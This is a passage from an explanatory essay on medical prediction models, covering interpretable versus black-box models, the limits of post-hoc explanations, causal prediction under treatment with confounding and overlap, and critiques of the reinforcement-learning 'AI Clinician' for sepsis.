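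The apartment experiments tested people using a model on individual cases, whereas the pneumonia team wanted experts to review the whole model before it affected any patient. Caruana says in the interview that many doctors never want to look at the model once it is in use, and would rather have a red, yellow or green light. So most of the benefit has to come from the earlier review. The note about the unusual apartment suggests that telling the experts what to look for would improve that review. A doctor who asks of each term "would we treat these patients differently?" will probably find more problems than a doctor who is asked only whether the curves look reasonable.

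### Explanations of black boxes

A hospital could instead keep its most accurate model and explain it afterwards. Rudin's main objection is that the explanation can't be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace the model. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user may not know which cases those are.

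An explanation can also match a model's outputs while using different features. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to approximate COMPAS, found that race was important in that model, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Similarly, an explanation of a pneumonia network could attribute an effect to wheezing when the network had learned it from asthma.

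In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested explanations on networks with known faults. In one test, the network estimated a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. The researchers stamped a hospital tag on every training image of a child before puberty, and the network learned to rely on it. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the tag to other images changed its answer to "before puberty" more than 85% of the time. They also planted faults using a striped pattern and a blurred background.

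The study tested three types of explanation. Heat maps colour the parts of an image that affect the output most. Concept scores measure how much the output depends on an idea the user chooses, such as "hospital tag". The third type lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

The heat maps usually highlighted the tag if the researchers knew about it and examined images that contained it. On images without the tag, the maps gave little sign that anything was wrong. The maps also often highlighted the tag in networks that did not rely on it. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

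Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants who had not been warned about possible faults gave a faulty model a median score of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three types of explanation. The explanations made them more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model. Among participants who had been warned, only concept scores lowered the median to 2.

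The result may depend on how one measures success. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure for the same problem and concludes that some post-hoc explanations may reveal faults the user doesn't know about.

A confounded pattern is harder to detect with a heat map than reliance on a hospital tag. Suppose that a network learned from chest X-rays that patients with signs of asthma rarely die of pneumonia. A perfectly faithful heat map would highlight the lungs, where a doctor would expect the network to look. It would not show that the signs lowered the predicted risk, or that treatment was the reason. Rudin gives an image of a dog for which the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "flute" look essentially the same.

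Explanations should work better when the data is a table of named features. A SHAP plot of the pneumonia network would probably show asthma lowering the predicted risk, and a doctor could object to that as easily as to the rule. Language models can also audit a black box using only its predictions, as GPT-6 Astra did with the stroke models. For this kind of data, b may not be far below r, which weakens the case for requiring a readable model.

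### Trials with clinicians

Regulators have hoped that explanations would let clinicians catch a model's mistakes as they use it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 trial in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read real cases of respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the predictions they saw came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that predicted a high chance of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over.

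The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. The table shows how the models changed that.

| Model's predictions | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps for the biased model highlighted irrelevant areas, such as bones whose low density was a sign of old age, but showing them to clinicians recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost. The margin of error runs from 3 points worse to 7 points better, so the difference could be due to chance, though a modest benefit remains possible. Each clinician saw only three biased predictions, and someone who saw dozens of heat maps centred on the spine might become suspicious.

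Most other trials don't test what happens when the model is wrong. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with heat maps added, but the gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. The review rated eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as being at low risk of bias.

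*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit from explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice. An explanation that makes people more likely to agree with a model will look helpful in such a study, even if it would make them just as likely to agree with bad advice. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, research by Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who works on medical AI, suggests that people find explainable systems more trustworthy even when those systems are less accurate.

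There is therefore good evidence that post-hoc explanations are unreliable for images and for clinicians working case by case, but much less evidence that they are unreliable for a careful review of a model that uses named features.

### Reading one model to check another

A hospital could take a middle course between requiring readable models and relying on explanations. It could train a readable model on the same data as the black box, have doctors search the readable model for confounded patterns, and check the black box for those patterns before using it. The pneumonia team did half of this by accident when they found a pattern in the rule learner's output that the network had almost certainly learned too.

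The black box might still contain patterns that the readable model missed. This is most worrying when the black box is much more accurate, because it must then have learned something the readable model didn't. On the dataset where the network led by 0.09, the readable model left a lot unexplained. When the two models are equally accurate, the readable one probably contains most of the patterns that matter, but there is also little reason to prefer the black box.

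The middle course is therefore least safe where a hospital has most reason to want it. It may still be better than using no model, depending on how good doctors' unaided decisions are. Rudin also sees a use for black boxes during development, to find out how accurate a model for the task could be.

### Whether validation would catch the asthma pattern

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam warn against requiring models in clinical use to be explainable. Because explanations are unreliable for individual patients, they prefer rigorous validation on data from the original source and from elsewhere.

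Medicine gives good reason to put results ahead of explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and surrounding tissue in cancer patients, because they reasoned that taking out more tissue would keep the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was wrong.

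The mastectomy example is also a warning for people who edit readable models. An expert who changes a risk curve because it looks implausible relies on the same kind of judgement that misled those surgeons.

But the comparison with drugs supports only validation that tests whether patients benefit. Doctors adopted lithium because patients did better when they took it. A trial of the model in use would meet that standard, but an accuracy test on past patients, which the asthma pattern passes, does not show whether using the model helps patients.

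If Ghassemi and colleagues propose only testing predictions on more patients, their approach would miss the asthma pattern. If they also propose randomised trials, these could catch the harm, provided the researchers had a reason to examine asthma patients separately. Reading the model is a good way to find such a reason. A trial can then show whether the experts were right to worry, which reading the model cannot. The two sides disagree about which check a hospital may skip, but there is a good case for requiring both when a model decides who loses care.

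Rudin adds a practical argument about facts a model doesn't use. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this, so they can't properly allow for it. A doctor using the pneumonia model would also want to know that treatment is not among its inputs. But a list of the 46 findings it uses would show that without a readable model, and a developer could supply such a list with almost any black box that works from a table.

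For tables of named features, the argument justifies using readable models as a strong default. A hospital planning to withdraw care based on predictions should try a good readable model first, and should expect to lose little accuracy. The argument doesn't justify an absolute rule, because a readable model could be much less accurate on some data, and auditing a black box may work nearly as well.

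### Large neural networks

Hospitals can't simply replace models that read scans or doctors' notes with an additive model. A strict interpretability requirement would rule out most such systems, including any that save lives. The case for accepting them depends on how well researchers can inspect large networks, which they can currently do only partly.

Researchers have had some success with very small networks, including some that a language model repaired using a written protocol. Large networks are much harder. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations they tested only sometimes reveal a planted fault, even when people use them to look for that fault, and that the task may need a completely different kind of method. They tested only image networks, but they cite a similar experiment on text by Bastings and colleagues, in which how well an explanation method worked depended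 on the task and the planted signal.

A hospital that wanted to rely on a newer method could test it the same way, by planting a pattern and asking people who don't know about it to find it. To test whether they can find a confounded pattern, the hospital should plant one that involves a real medical condition whose treatment works, so that nothing the method highlights looks out of place.

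## Predicting outcomes under a treatment not usually given

Inspecting a model can reveal that its 5% prediction for asthma patients probably depends on hospital care, but it can't tell a doctor how many of them would die at home. That takes a model with a different target. A prediction under intervention estimates the outcome if patients received a stated treatment, whatever doctors usually gave them. In symbols, the target is

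E[Y^t | x],

the average outcome among patients with findings x if all of them received treatment t. An ordinary outcome prediction model estimates E[Y | x] instead, which blends the outcomes of whatever treatments those patients happened to get.

In *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, Schulam and Saria (2017) argue for changing the target in this way because they consider ordinary models unreliable, and sometimes dangerous, for deciding whether to treat.

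### Choosing the question

Treatment often starts after the prediction is made, in which case "the risk of death" can mean several things. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven et al., 2020) distinguishes four of these meanings and illustrates the choice between them with data on people with end-stage kidney disease.

The answers can be far apart, as an invented example shows. Doctors follow 100 patients for a year and start treating 30 of them during that time. Twelve patients die without starting treatment, and three die after starting it.

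| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many die, whatever treatment they get? | 15% |
| How many die or start treatment? | 42% |
| How many die before starting treatment? | 12% |
| How many would die if nobody could start treatment? | 12%, plus an unknown number of the 30 |

If 10 of the 30 treated patients would have died without treatment, the last answer is 22%. A doctor deciding whether to withhold treatment needs that figure, but it is the only one of the four that we can't get by counting.

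### What has to be true

Researchers can estimate E[Y^t | x] from ordinary records under three assumptions. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team might examine these assumptions before building anything.

**The treatment is well defined.** "Treated at home" has to mean much the same thing for every patient, and one patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome. In the pneumonia records, "hospital" may be too coarse a label, and "home" can be vague. Cooper and colleagues noted in 1997 that deciding whether to treat someone at home should include considering whether family members could help.

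**There are no unmeasured common causes of treatment and outcome.** Among patients with the same recorded findings, whether a patient was sent home must be unrelated to how they would have done at home. This assumption fails if a doctor keeps someone in hospital because they look frail but doesn't record it. Gutman and colleagues stress that no test on the data can confirm the assumption. They advise fixing the exact moment of the decision and asking what the doctor knew then, which narrows the list of possible common causes. Fixing the moment also rules out later inputs, such as the 48-hour readings in the pneumonia data.

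**There is overlap.** Every kind of patient must have had some chance of receiving each treatment in the comparison. If the records include the treatment, a team can check this assumption, unlike the one about common causes.

With these assumptions, the argument from records to prediction is short.

1. Among patients with findings x, those who received t would do as well under t as those who didn't, because no unmeasured cause separates them: E[Y^t | x] = E[Y^t | x, T = t].
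2. For patients who received t, the recorded outcome is the outcome under t, because the treatment is well defined: E[Y^t | x, T = t] = E[Y | x, T = t].
3. Overlap guarantees that such patients exist, so a model can learn the right-hand side from them.

### Two ways to reach the same number

In an invented region, unlike in the invented hospital, doctors send some asthma patients home. Half of the region's 1,000 asthma patients have mild pneumonia and half have severe pneumonia, and the records include how severe each case is.

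| Pneumonia | Patients | Sent home | Would die at home | Would die in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 500 | 400 | 8% | 2% |
| Severe | 500 | 50 | 32% | 8% |

If all 1,000 patients went home, 20% would die, and if all went to hospital, 5% would, the same figures as before. But of the 450 who actually went home, 48 died, or 10.7%. That is about half the 20% risk for all patients because doctors mostly sent home the mild cases.

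Adjustment corrects this by estimating the risk at home separately for each level of severity and then averaging over all the patients, not just those who went home:

0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 32% = 20%.

Weighting gets there by making the home patients resemble the whole group. Each one counts as 1 divided by the chance that a patient like them went home. That chance, the propensity score, was 80% for mild cases and 10% for severe ones, so a mild case counts as 1.25 patients and a severe case as 10. The 450 people now stand for 500 + 500 = 1,000 patients, and their 48 deaths for 32 × 1.25 + 16 × 10 = 200. The result is again 20%. In general,

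E[Y^t] = E[ 1(T = t) · Y / P(T = t | x) ],

where 1(T = t) is 1 for patients who received t and 0 for everyone else. Among patients with findings x, a share P(T = t | x) received t, and dividing by that share cancels it out.

Adjustment requires a good model of outcomes, and weighting requires a good model of doctors' decisions. "Doubly robust" methods combine the two models and give the right average if either is correct. These methods protect against a badly fitted model but not against a missing common cause, since both models would lack it.

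The correction makes the estimate less certain because half of it comes from just 50 people with severe pneumonia. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 27%. If all 1,000 patients had gone home, the interval would have run from about 18% to 22%.

### Why the asthma records can't give the answer

In the original invented hospital, all 1,000 asthma patients were admitted and none went home. Adjustment would need the death rate among asthma patients sent home, which can't be calculated because there were none. Weighting would need to divide by their probability of being sent home, which is zero. The records would look the same if the risk at home were 5%, 20% or 50%, so no method can recover the true value of 20% from them, however many patients they cover.

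Software may produce a prediction anyway. Suppose the hospital had sent home some patients without asthma, and 12% of them died, compared with 10% of similar patients in hospital. A logistic regression with one term for asthma and one for place of care would estimate that being at home multiplies the odds of death by about 1.23. It would then predict that the asthma patients' risk of death would be about 6% at home, compared with 5% in hospital.

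The prediction rests on the assumption that hospital care helps asthma patients no more than it helps others. Nothing in the data supports this assumption, and in this example it is badly wrong. A flexible model might produce a different prediction, but the data would not support that one either.

A team can guard against this by estimating each patient's chance of receiving each treatment and declining to predict outcomes under a treatment where that chance is close to zero. On the real pneumonia records, this check would have ruled out every prediction about home care. It couldn't have been applied to the choice between intensive care and a ward, because the findings didn't record which one each patient received.

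### Where the missing number could come from

Hospitals differ in whom they admit, so pooling their records may create overlap that no single hospital has. The pneumonia team's second dataset had some of this variation by design. According to Cooper and colleagues (2005), the researchers who collected it chose Pittsburgh and Boston partly because earlier work suggested that the two areas managed patients differently. But an asthma patient sent home by one hospital may be healthier than one admitted by another, so pooled records still need to include the common causes of treatment and outcome.

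Sometimes a factor such as distance to a hospital influences treatment without otherwise affecting the outcome, as in the study of Medicare patients and intensive care. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, point out two limits of using such factors to estimate a treatment's effect. Credible ones are hard to find, and a simple one usually reveals the average effect only for people whose treatment it changed, whom nobody can identify in advance among new patients.

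The most obvious remedy is data on outpatients, which the second dataset had. It also had 158 clinical variables, recorded as the first values available to physicians, which makes the assumption about common causes easier to defend. But the 2005 paper didn't model inpatients and outpatients separately, as planned in 1997, and its estimate of savings assumes that moving a patient home doesn't affect the outcome.

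The paper's counts allow a rough check of that assumption. Of the 686 test patients, 280 were treated at home, and five of them died or had another of the serious outcomes that the network predicted. The network would have admitted 18 of these 280 patients, three of whom had such an outcome, and sent home the other 262, two of whom did. It would also have sent home 132 patients who were treated in hospital, and three of them had such an outcome. So among patients whom the network placed below the same threshold, the rate was 0.8% at home and 2.3% in hospital.

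With five events in all, the difference could easily be due to chance. Its direction is what one would expect if doctors had admitted people for good reasons that the network's score didn't capture. If so, the 132 might have done worse at home than the assumption implies.

When the records can't give a single number, they may still give a range. In the invented region, 48 asthma patients died at home and 550 were in hospital. If all 550 would have survived at home, the whole group's risk of dying at home would be 4.8%, and if all 550 would have died there, it would be 59.8%. If we assume that hospital care never causes a death, the lower figure rises to 8.6%, the share who died in either place. In the original hospital, where nobody with asthma went home, the same reasoning gives a range of 5% to 100%. Medical knowledge could narrow that range, but the result would be an expert's judgement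 and not a finding from the records.

Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would both create overlap and remove common causes of treatment and outcome. The 1997 team's ethical objection concerned severely ill people, and it is much weaker for patients about whom doctors are undecided. The outcome under the treatment not usually given is hardest to learn for the patients doctors are surest about. Doctors who are sure that asthma patients belong in hospital won't enrol them in such a trial, for the same reason that they never send them home.

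### Scores that survive a change in treatment

Some methods avoid estimating the outcome under each treatment. *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* (Dyagilev and Saria, 2015) trains a score on comparisons of severity instead of on deaths. Even if doctors always rescue a certain kind of patient, a clinician can still judge which of two patients is sicker.

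They demonstrated this with an invented flu in which a patient's temperature or white blood cell count drifts upward through ten levels, and the patient dies at the tenth. Patients at levels six to nine may receive a treatment that returns them to a safe level. The researchers simulated 1,000 patients for training and 1,000 for testing, and changed which patients doctors treated.

| Who received treatment at each step | AUC, logistic regression trained on deaths | AUC, scores trained on comparisons |
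|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.974 | 0.973–0.974 |
| 10% of severe fevers, in training and testing | 0.978 | 0.990–0.991 |
| 30% of severe fevers in training, nobody in testing | 0.769 | 0.973–0.981 |
| 30% of severe fevers in training, 30% of severely high cell counts in testing | 0.510 | 0.978–0.996 |

The model trained on deaths did very well while treatment stayed the same, but did no better than guessing when doctors switched from treating one sign to treating the other.

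The comparisons in this simulation came from a rule that matched how the disease worked, which favored the method. For real patients with sepsis, the researchers generated comparisons from a clinical guideline that could grade, on average, less than 40% of a patient's data entries. The method also gives only a ranking, not a probability. For asthma, it would work only if the clinicians making the comparisons already thought that asthma made a patient sicker.

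Other methods are designed to predict the outcome itself over a whole series of treatments. This is harder than predicting the outcome of a single decision, because a blood pressure reading may be both the result of this morning's drug and the reason for this afternoon's. Simply adjusting for the reading then removes part of the morning drug's effect. Schulam and Saria propose a model that predicts how a patient's readings would change under a stated sequence of future treatments. They demonstrate it for risk prediction and for comparing treatment plans for an individual.

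Methods of this kind usually have to be fitted separately to each dataset. *A Foundation Model for Policy In-Context Longitudinal Causal Effect Estimation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one large model on simulated patients, for whom a computer can generate the outcome under any treatment policy. Given a new dataset and a policy, the model predicts outcomes without further training. It had the lowest error in six of seven benchmark settings and ran roughly 100 to 5,000 times faster than a comparably accurate method. It still requires a well-defined treatment, overlap and no unmeasured common causes at every step. Training on simulations can't supply facts that a hospital never recorded.

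### Allowing for what nobody recorded

If the invented region's records don't include severity, adjustment and weighting can't correct for it, and both give 10.7%. Recent methods replace the assumption of no unmeasured common causes with a limit on how strong such causes could be. The limit, usually written Γ, is the largest factor by which a patient's true odds of getting a treatment may differ from the odds that the records imply.

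In the region, 45% of asthma patients went home, so each home patient stands for about 2.2 patients. With Γ = 3, a given patient's true chance of going home could be between 21% and 71%. In the worst case, the patients who died at home were the kind doctors rarely sent home, and each stands for 4.7 patients. The 48 deaths then count as 224, and the risk at home is 22%. In the best case, each death stands for 1.4 patients and the risk is 7%.

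The true 20% lies inside that range, but with Γ = 2 the range would be 8% to 17%, which excludes it. Gutman and colleagues note that this kind of uncertainty doesn't shrink with sample size, so a million more records wouldn't narrow either range, though recording severity would. They suggest that a system make no recommendation when the range for a treatment's effect includes both benefit and harm.

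*Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (Edmonds, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses such a limit to build risk scores for allocating scarce help, such as housing. The scores estimate the risk of a bad outcome if a person gets no help. A caseworker may learn about domestic violence in conversation and never log it, so the people who received housing differ from the others in ways the data don't show. The method weights the people who got no help, as in the region, but looks for the score that performs best under the least favourable weights Γ allows.

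Two further conditions rule out absurd weights. The first is that the weighted group must have the same mix of recorded characteristics as the whole population. The second is that past decision-makers' private knowledge must, on average, have helped them find the people in greater need. In the region, the second condition would raise the bottom of the range from 7% to 10.7%, but it would be wrong to impose it if doctors' hunches had been misleading.

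Edmonds and colleagues tested the scores on 15 public datasets. They treated the recorded outcomes as what would happen without help, then hid some of them by simulating decisions about who got help, which depended partly on those outcomes. The table gives the calibration error, where 0 is perfect. The left column compares two otherwise identical people, one who would do well without help and one who would not. It shows the first person's odds of getting no help divided by the second person's.

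| Strength of hidden confounding | Ordinary weighting | Robust score, Γ ≈ 7.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 0.061 | 0.109 |
| 7.4 | 0.146 | 0.121 |
| 20 | 0.201 | 0.145 |
| 55 | 0.253 | 0.177 |

A model with access to every outcome had an error of 0.050. The robust score therefore recovers only part of the accuracy lost to hidden confounding, and when there was no hidden confounding, it nearly doubled the error. It also improved the ranking of people much less than the calibration. At the strongest setting, the correlation with the best possible ranking rose only from 0.49 to 0.51.

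So a good deal depends on the choice of Γ, which can't be determined from the data. Jin and colleagues suggest leaving out each recorded factor in turn, seeing how much the estimated odds of treatment change, and assuming that a hidden factor is about as influential as those. This is sensible, but doctors may well rely most on something that isn't recorded. The choice of Γ can change who gets help. In data from an American job-training programme, a rule that ignored hidden confounding would have trained nearly everyone, while Jin and colleagues' rule became more selective as they allowed for more confounding.

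Another approach is to record the missing causes. Doctors' notes often mention symptoms that are missing from the tables, and a language model that condenses the notes into numbers may lose them. Arno and Demeester have experts mark the relevant facts in the training records. Their method uses these facts to estimate how much each past patient gained from treatment, then trains a second model to predict that gain from the unmarked record, so doctors don't have to annotate anything for new patients.

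The researchers used artificial medical records to test how much the annotations matter. They scored each method on how well it ranked patients by benefit, with lower scores being better. A perfect ranking scored −0.74. The full method scored −0.56, and its score worsened steadily to −0.38 as the researchers removed five of the annotated causes. Ranking patients by untreated risk alone scored −0.22. But the annotations were simulated from the true symptoms, and real experts would miss some. Even perfect annotations wouldn't help for asthma patients whom nobody ever sent home.

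### Checking a prediction about care that patients didn't get

An ordinary model is easy to test because the test set includes the outcome it predicts for every patient. A model that predicts risk at home can be compared directly only with patients who went home, and good results on that test can be misleading.

When the region's records omit severity, a model trained on the home patients predicts a 10.7% risk for everyone with asthma. Among new patients whom doctors send home in the same way, 10.7% die, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. But of the 550 patients who were in hospital, 27.6% would have died at home. A new recommendation rule might send these patients home, and the calibration test doesn't measure how accurate the model is for them.

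Weighting the test patients to resemble the whole group would fix this only if the weights took severity into account. If severity is missing from both the training and test records, the weighted test also gives 10.7% and appears to confirm the model. Using everyone's recorded outcomes doesn't help either, because a correct model would look wrong when it predicted a 20% risk for a group in which 8.6% died.

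Coston, Mishler and colleagues address this problem in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2020), with child-welfare screening as their real example. Staff who receive a report about a child decide whether to investigate. An investigation that prevents harm can make a family look low-risk in the data. The researchers redefine the usual accuracy and fairness measures in terms of the outcome under a stated decision, and estimate them with doubly robust methods. They found that making a model fairer by a standard measure can make it less fair by the redefined version. Their estimates also depend on overlap and on having recorded the common causes.

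Because the true answer is missing from real records, researchers mostly test these methods on partly or wholly simulated data. Arno and Demeester used real intensive care records only to compare which patients each method would treat, since those records couldn't show which method was best. Simulations can show whether a method works when its assumptions hold and how quickly it fails as they weaken, but not whether they hold in a particular hospital. Edmonds and colleagues' main experiments, for instance, used hidden confounding of much the same form as their method assumes, although they report that it also did well under a less convenient form.

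A trial that randomises clinicians does not need these assumptions, but it tests whether using the model helps patients, not whether the model correctly predicts their risk at home.

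## Systems that recommend actions directly

The pneumonia team had to turn a predicted risk into a decision, which gave people a chance to notice that the risk was the wrong quantity to base it on. Some newer systems skip this step and output the action itself, such as a drug dose. They still learn from records of past care, so confounded patterns can make their recommendations wrong too.

### A sepsis policy learned from records

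The best-known example is the "AI Clinician", which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Every four hours, it recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels) for sepsis patients in intensive care. Doctors vary widely in how much of each treatment they give.

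The system uses reinforcement learning, which searches for the sequence of actions that earns the most reward. This usually works by trial and error, but experimenting on patients this way would be unethical, so the researchers used records of 17,083 admissions from the MIMIC database.

1. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps and grouped similar steps into 750 states, using 48 variables.
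2. They divided the doses of each treatment into five levels, which gave 25 possible actions.
3. For each state and action, they counted how often patients moved to each other state, ignoring transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
4. They set a reward of 100 for surviving 90 days and −100 for dying, and calculated which action in each state led to the highest expected reward.

If T(s′ | s, a) is the share of patients who moved from state s to state s′ after action a, the value of a state under the best policy is

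V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s′) + γV(s′)].

R is the reward, and γ, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. The calculation relies entirely on T, which describes what happened after doctors chose an action, but the recommendation should depend on what would happen if the system chose that action. The two match only if patients in the same state who received different doses were otherwise alike.

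To score the policy without trying it, the researchers gave more weight to past patients whose doctors had happened to act as the policy would. Each patient's weight is a product over all the steps of their stay:

w = Π π_AI(a | s) / π_doctors(a | s).

Each π is the probability of taking the recorded action under that policy. This applies the propensity weighting used for a single treatment at every decision.

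The AI policy had a median score of 84.5 on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. It recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors gave them 17% of the time. Patients whose doses happened to match its advice had the lowest death rate.

The score itself is a reason for doubt. With rewards of 100 and −100, a score of 84.5 implies that fewer than 8% of patients would die, whereas 16.4% died in hospital. Halving deaths by adjusting two existing treatments would be extraordinary when, according to Komorowski and colleagues, every attempt to develop new treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had failed.

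### How hidden severity flatters a policy

Both the learning and the scoring can go wrong. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 patients look identical in the records, but doctors at the bedside can tell that half of them are much sicker.

| Severity (not recorded) | Patients | Given the drug | Die with the drug | Die without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 500 | 100 | 8% | 10% |
| Severe | 500 | 400 | 40% | 50% |

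The drug helps both severe and milder cases. But 33.6% of treated patients die, compared with 18% of untreated ones, because doctors mostly give it to the severe cases. A system that learns from these records will recommend withholding the drug from everyone.

The new policy scores better than the doctors' decisions. Only the untreated patients match it, so the scoring method estimates a death rate of 18%, compared with 25.8% under the doctors. In reality, 30% would die if nobody received the drug, and 24% if everybody did.

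Something similar appeared in the AI Clinician's own results. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that a policy of never giving either treatment outscored the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model its developers had built.

Recording severity doesn't always solve the problem. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained policies on 19,275 sepsis patients from the same database. The policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the worst severity scores. Most of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm favoured an option that doctors had rarely or never tried. The AI Clinician's exclusion of rare transitions gives some protection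 against this failure of overlap.

### How much evidence the scores contain

Gottesman and colleagues also counted how many patients determined a policy's score. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received exactly the treatment that the learned policy recommended throughout their stay. Those patients were atypical, staying for an average of 3.7 steps compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

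The AI Clinician's developers tried to use more of the data by scoring a softened policy, which took the recommended action 99% of the time and spread the remaining 1% over the other 24 actions. But if doctors were equally likely to choose the recommended action or a particular alternative, a patient whose doctor chose the alternative once would still get about 2,400 times less weight than if the doctor had followed the policy.

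It is also weak evidence that the advice is good if patients did best when their doses matched it. Gottesman and colleagues plotted deaths against the gap between the recommended and actual doses. The death rate was lowest where the gap was zero, but they got much the same curve for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses, and most of the policies' recommended doses were close to zero on the scale of the plot, so the patients with large gaps were mainly the sicker ones.

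The recommendations also depended on arbitrary choices. When Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 states and repeated the process from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

Three of the AI Clinician's developers, including Komorowski, co-authored both that paper and *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019). The guidelines conclude that learning from records will be most reliable for refining existing practice, because a policy close to what doctors already do matches the treatment that more patients received.

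### The dispute and later evidence

Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the AI Clinician from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. For one patient, it recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. They also objected to the four-hour steps, because a patient's pressure can collapse and then recover after a vasopressor within a single step, so the patient is recorded as having normal pressure and receiving the drug.

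Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that a single patient was weak evidence. They agreed that four-hour time steps were coarse. They attributed the high score for giving no drugs to the scoring method, which counts only the healthiest patients when it evaluates that policy. They argued that the AI policy did not get its score this way, since it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave.

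They were right that the critics had not tested the AI Clinician itself. But in explaining the no-drug score, they conceded that the method can rate a dangerous policy highly. The AI Clinician recommended more vasopressors, so it didn't simply copy the healthiest patients' lack of treatment. Severity may still have affected the rest of its advice or its score.

In a simulation, researchers can check a policy's estimated performance by running the policy. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a test in a sepsis simulator where the usual methods overestimated how well a learned policy would perform. The policy performed poorly when it was run.

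Trials have tested the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice. The American CLOVERS trial (2023) compared restricted fluids and earlier vasopressors with giving more fluid first, and found similar death rates. *ARISE FLUIDS* (2026) randomised emergency patients with early septic shock between similar strategies and measured days alive and out of hospital over 90 days. Such trials can show whether a strategy helps on average, but they can't validate a system whose advice varies across 750 patient states. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, says that policies of this kind need prospective evaluation before deployment.

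A narrower system would be easier to check. Gutman and colleagues recommend focusing on a single decision with a few options that suit most patients. Their example is how to use diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, in heart failure patients who develop kidney injury.

### Copying a consequence of the expert's action

A system can also learn to copy doctors without trying to improve on them. This avoids the original asthma problem. In the invented hospital where doctors admit every asthma patient, such a system would admit them too, and their low death rate would not affect the decision.

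A system trained to imitate people can match their actions by relying on the wrong cues. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a system that learns to drive from recordings that show the dashboard's brake light. The light comes on because the driver brakes, but the system can learn to use it as the cue for braking.

Suppose a recording has 10,000 moments and 50 stops, each 20 moments long, and the brake light responds one moment late. The rule "brake when the light is on" misses the first moment of each stop and brakes for one moment too long at the end. That makes 100 errors, so the rule is 99% accurate on the recording. When the system drives by itself, it misses all 50 stops, because the light comes on only after braking starts and the system brakes only when the light is on.

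Extra information can make an imitator worse, since removing the light from the inputs would force the system to rely on its view of the road. Nobody usually knows in advance which inputs are consequences of the action, so De Haan and colleagues let the system try different sets of inputs in the environment or ask an expert what to do in selected situations. Both methods are harder to use with patients.

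A model that recommends treatment can learn to repeat the previous dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) compared two sepsis models, one with the patient's past treatment as an input and one without. The model with past treatment imitated doctors much more closely, with a mean squared error of 0.0098 against 0.0742 for the other.

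They then raised each patient's recorded lactate and left the other inputs alone. High lactate can mean that the organs are getting too little oxygen, and guidelines call for more intensive treatment. The model without past treatment raised its doses by about 10%. The model with past treatment, which was the better imitator, lowered its doses by about 15% at moderate to high lactate levels, though the doses partly recovered at the highest levels.

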